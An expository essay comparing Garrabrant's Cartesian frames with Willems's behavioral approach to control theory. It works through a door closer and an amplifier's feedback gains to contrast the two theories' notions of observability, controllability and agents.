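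The formula also applies to the door closer. The shared state f consists of the common angle and speed. Each f has a full table, with possible closer designs as rows and possible pushes on the door as columns. The two heated plates from an earlier section resemble Garrabrant's example even more, since their temperatures must agree along the whole surface where they touch.

An installer who prefers a single frame can assign the shared angle and speed to the environment. The options are then just choices of the closer's mass, spring and damper, and every design has an outcome for every motion of the door. Control engineers do something similar when they count the closer's moving parts as part of the door. In both cases, moving the boundary away from where the two devices meet restores the Cartesian product of the agent's options and the environment's.

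### Observing the sign of a sound

The engineer in the first table cannot observe whether y is positive. The event y > 0 meets one necessary condition for observability, because the column for d = 4 contains only positive values and the column for d = −4 only negative ones. But observability also requires an option that acts like k = 0 when y is positive and like k = 3 when it is not. That option's row would be (4, −1), which is not in the table.

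If the gain can depend on the sign of y, the engineer chooses one of three gains for positive y and one of three for negative y, which gives nine options. The rows pair each of 4, 2 and 1 with each of −4, −2 and −1, so y > 0 is observable. In Garrabrant's terms, the engineer with three fixed gains is an additive subagent of the engineer with nine options, because both face the same environments and the first has fewer options.

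This only works because none of the three gains reverses the sign of the voice. A gain of −3 does, since it gives y = −d/2. If that gain is available, the column for d = 4 contains −2 as well as three positive values, so y > 0 is not observable, and adding more options cannot make it observable. To see why, suppose the amplifier uses k = −3 when y is positive and k = 0 otherwise, and the singer sings 4. If y is positive, the law gives y = −2, and if y is not positive, it gives y = 4. Both cases are inconsistent, so the loop has no solution. The opposite rule, with k = 0 for positive y and k = −3 otherwise, has two solutions, 4 and −2. The rule without a solution is an example of the contradiction in Garrabrant's proof about observable events.

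Each of the nine options combines one gain's response to positive sounds with another gain's response to negative sounds. Willems's definition of controllability similarly combines the past of one trajectory with the future of another. Both definitions require a set to contain certain mixtures of its members.

The likeness does not go much further. An observable event requires mixtures of options whose pieces belong to different environments, only one of which is real, whereas a controllable behavior contains mixtures of trajectories whose pieces both happen, one after the other. Willems also allows a transition between the pieces. Garrabrant's definition allows none, so the agent who had to check a forecast, which is much like a transition, could not observe rain in the detailed frame.

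Controllability has a closer counterpart in the requirement that a frame have no blank cells. In a table with a row for every past and a column for every future that begins after a fixed delay, each cell holds the trajectories with that past and that future. A linear behavior is controllable exactly when, for some delay, no cell is empty. In Fong and colleagues' terms, the past and the later future are then strongly disjoint parts. The table is still not a frame, because a cell usually holds many trajectories that differ during the delay.

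The two formalisms use the same words for different properties:

| | Willems | Cartesian frames |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | A behavior in which any past can lead, after a delay, to any future | An event that one option ensures and another prevents |
| Observable | A variable that other variables determine, given the system's laws | An event on which the agent can base any choice between two options |

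Controllability and observability exclude each other in Cartesian frames, but placing poles with a regular controller requires both. These results are compatible because the first concerns one event and one agent, while the second concerns a whole plant and the variables through which a controller acts on it.

### Options without physics, physics without options

A Cartesian frame contains options but has no built-in time or physics. Going from three gains to nine adds six rows to a table, and the definition of a frame doesn't require that anyone can build an amplifier that switches quickly enough. Time enters only if the worlds are histories, or if someone reconstructs it from the pattern of options.

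A behavior includes the dynamics but no agent who makes choices. Once the amplifier is connected, u = −y has the same status as the system's other laws. The behavior of the finished loop doesn't show that the engineer could have chosen k = 3, or which part is the controller.

In both formalisms, someone outside the model supplies the alternatives. For Willems, the first task in control theory is to describe the admissible controllers. A frame's definition includes the set A, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes an agent's ability to choose freely from A as the most fundamental building block. The choice of alternatives can matter as much as the physics. If a manufacturer removes the setting k = 0, the engineer can still ensure |y| ≤ 2 but can no longer prevent it, so the event stops being controllable, even though the hall, the singer and the laws of the remaining settings are unchanged.

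To bring the engineer into the model, we can treat the gain as another variable with the law k' = 0, which keeps it constant, and add a law for how the engineer decides, such as "use the lowest available gain that keeps |y| at or below 2". This decision law selects k = 1. The frame then has a single row, so the engineer controls nothing and, by Garrabrant's definition, observes everything. Without the decision law, all three gains are possible again, but the choice among them comes from outside the model.

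Some category theorists represent the chooser separately. *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) describes processes that interact in both directions with an environment and a "controller". For a learning program, the controller is an optimizer, such as a procedure that adjusts the program step by step to reduce its errors. For a game, it is a combination of players. A modeler still has to decide which optimizer to attach and what counts as an error.

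Smithe and Gavranović suggest a way to find agent-like parts instead of stipulating them. They propose that a living thing is a part that ensures its own compatibility with its environment. If someone could make this precise, the laws of the whole system would help determine where the boundary between the part and its environment belongs. They present the proposal as a first step and end their post with open questions.

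### Is the parallel only formal?

A skeptic can fairly object that these correspondences are too easy to find to mean much. Any function of two variables is a frame, and any subset of a set of conceivable outcomes is a behavior, so some translation between the two was bound to exist. Willems wanted to model physical devices and design controllers for them, while Garrabrant wanted to understand agents that are part of the world they act on. The strongest results in each theory also don't seem to transfer to the other. The elimination and pole placement theorems depend on linear differential equations, which frames do not have, and apparently nobody has used subagents to design a controller.

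The objection seems largely right about the mathematics so far. The translation is a short list of matching terms, and no deep theorem has been carried from either theory to the other. But the objection overlooks that both theories run into the same difficulty. Willems found, with an ordinary door closer, that two systems may be unable to combine their states freely. Garrabrant found the same with functions on a plane, and had to replace a product with a sum of products. We would not expect this agreement if the parallel were merely verbal.

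The dictionary also has some practical use. Anyone who describes a physical agent by a table of options assumes that every option has an outcome in every environment. If the laws are linear, checking regularity tests this assumption directly from the equations, without a list of all possible disturbances, and counting the states shows whether the starting conditions also combine freely. In the other direction, a control engineer can use Garrabrant's test on columns to detect a problem with a switching rule before solving the loop. If even one available gain can change the sign of y while the voice stays the same, some rule that switches gains according to that sign will have no solution.
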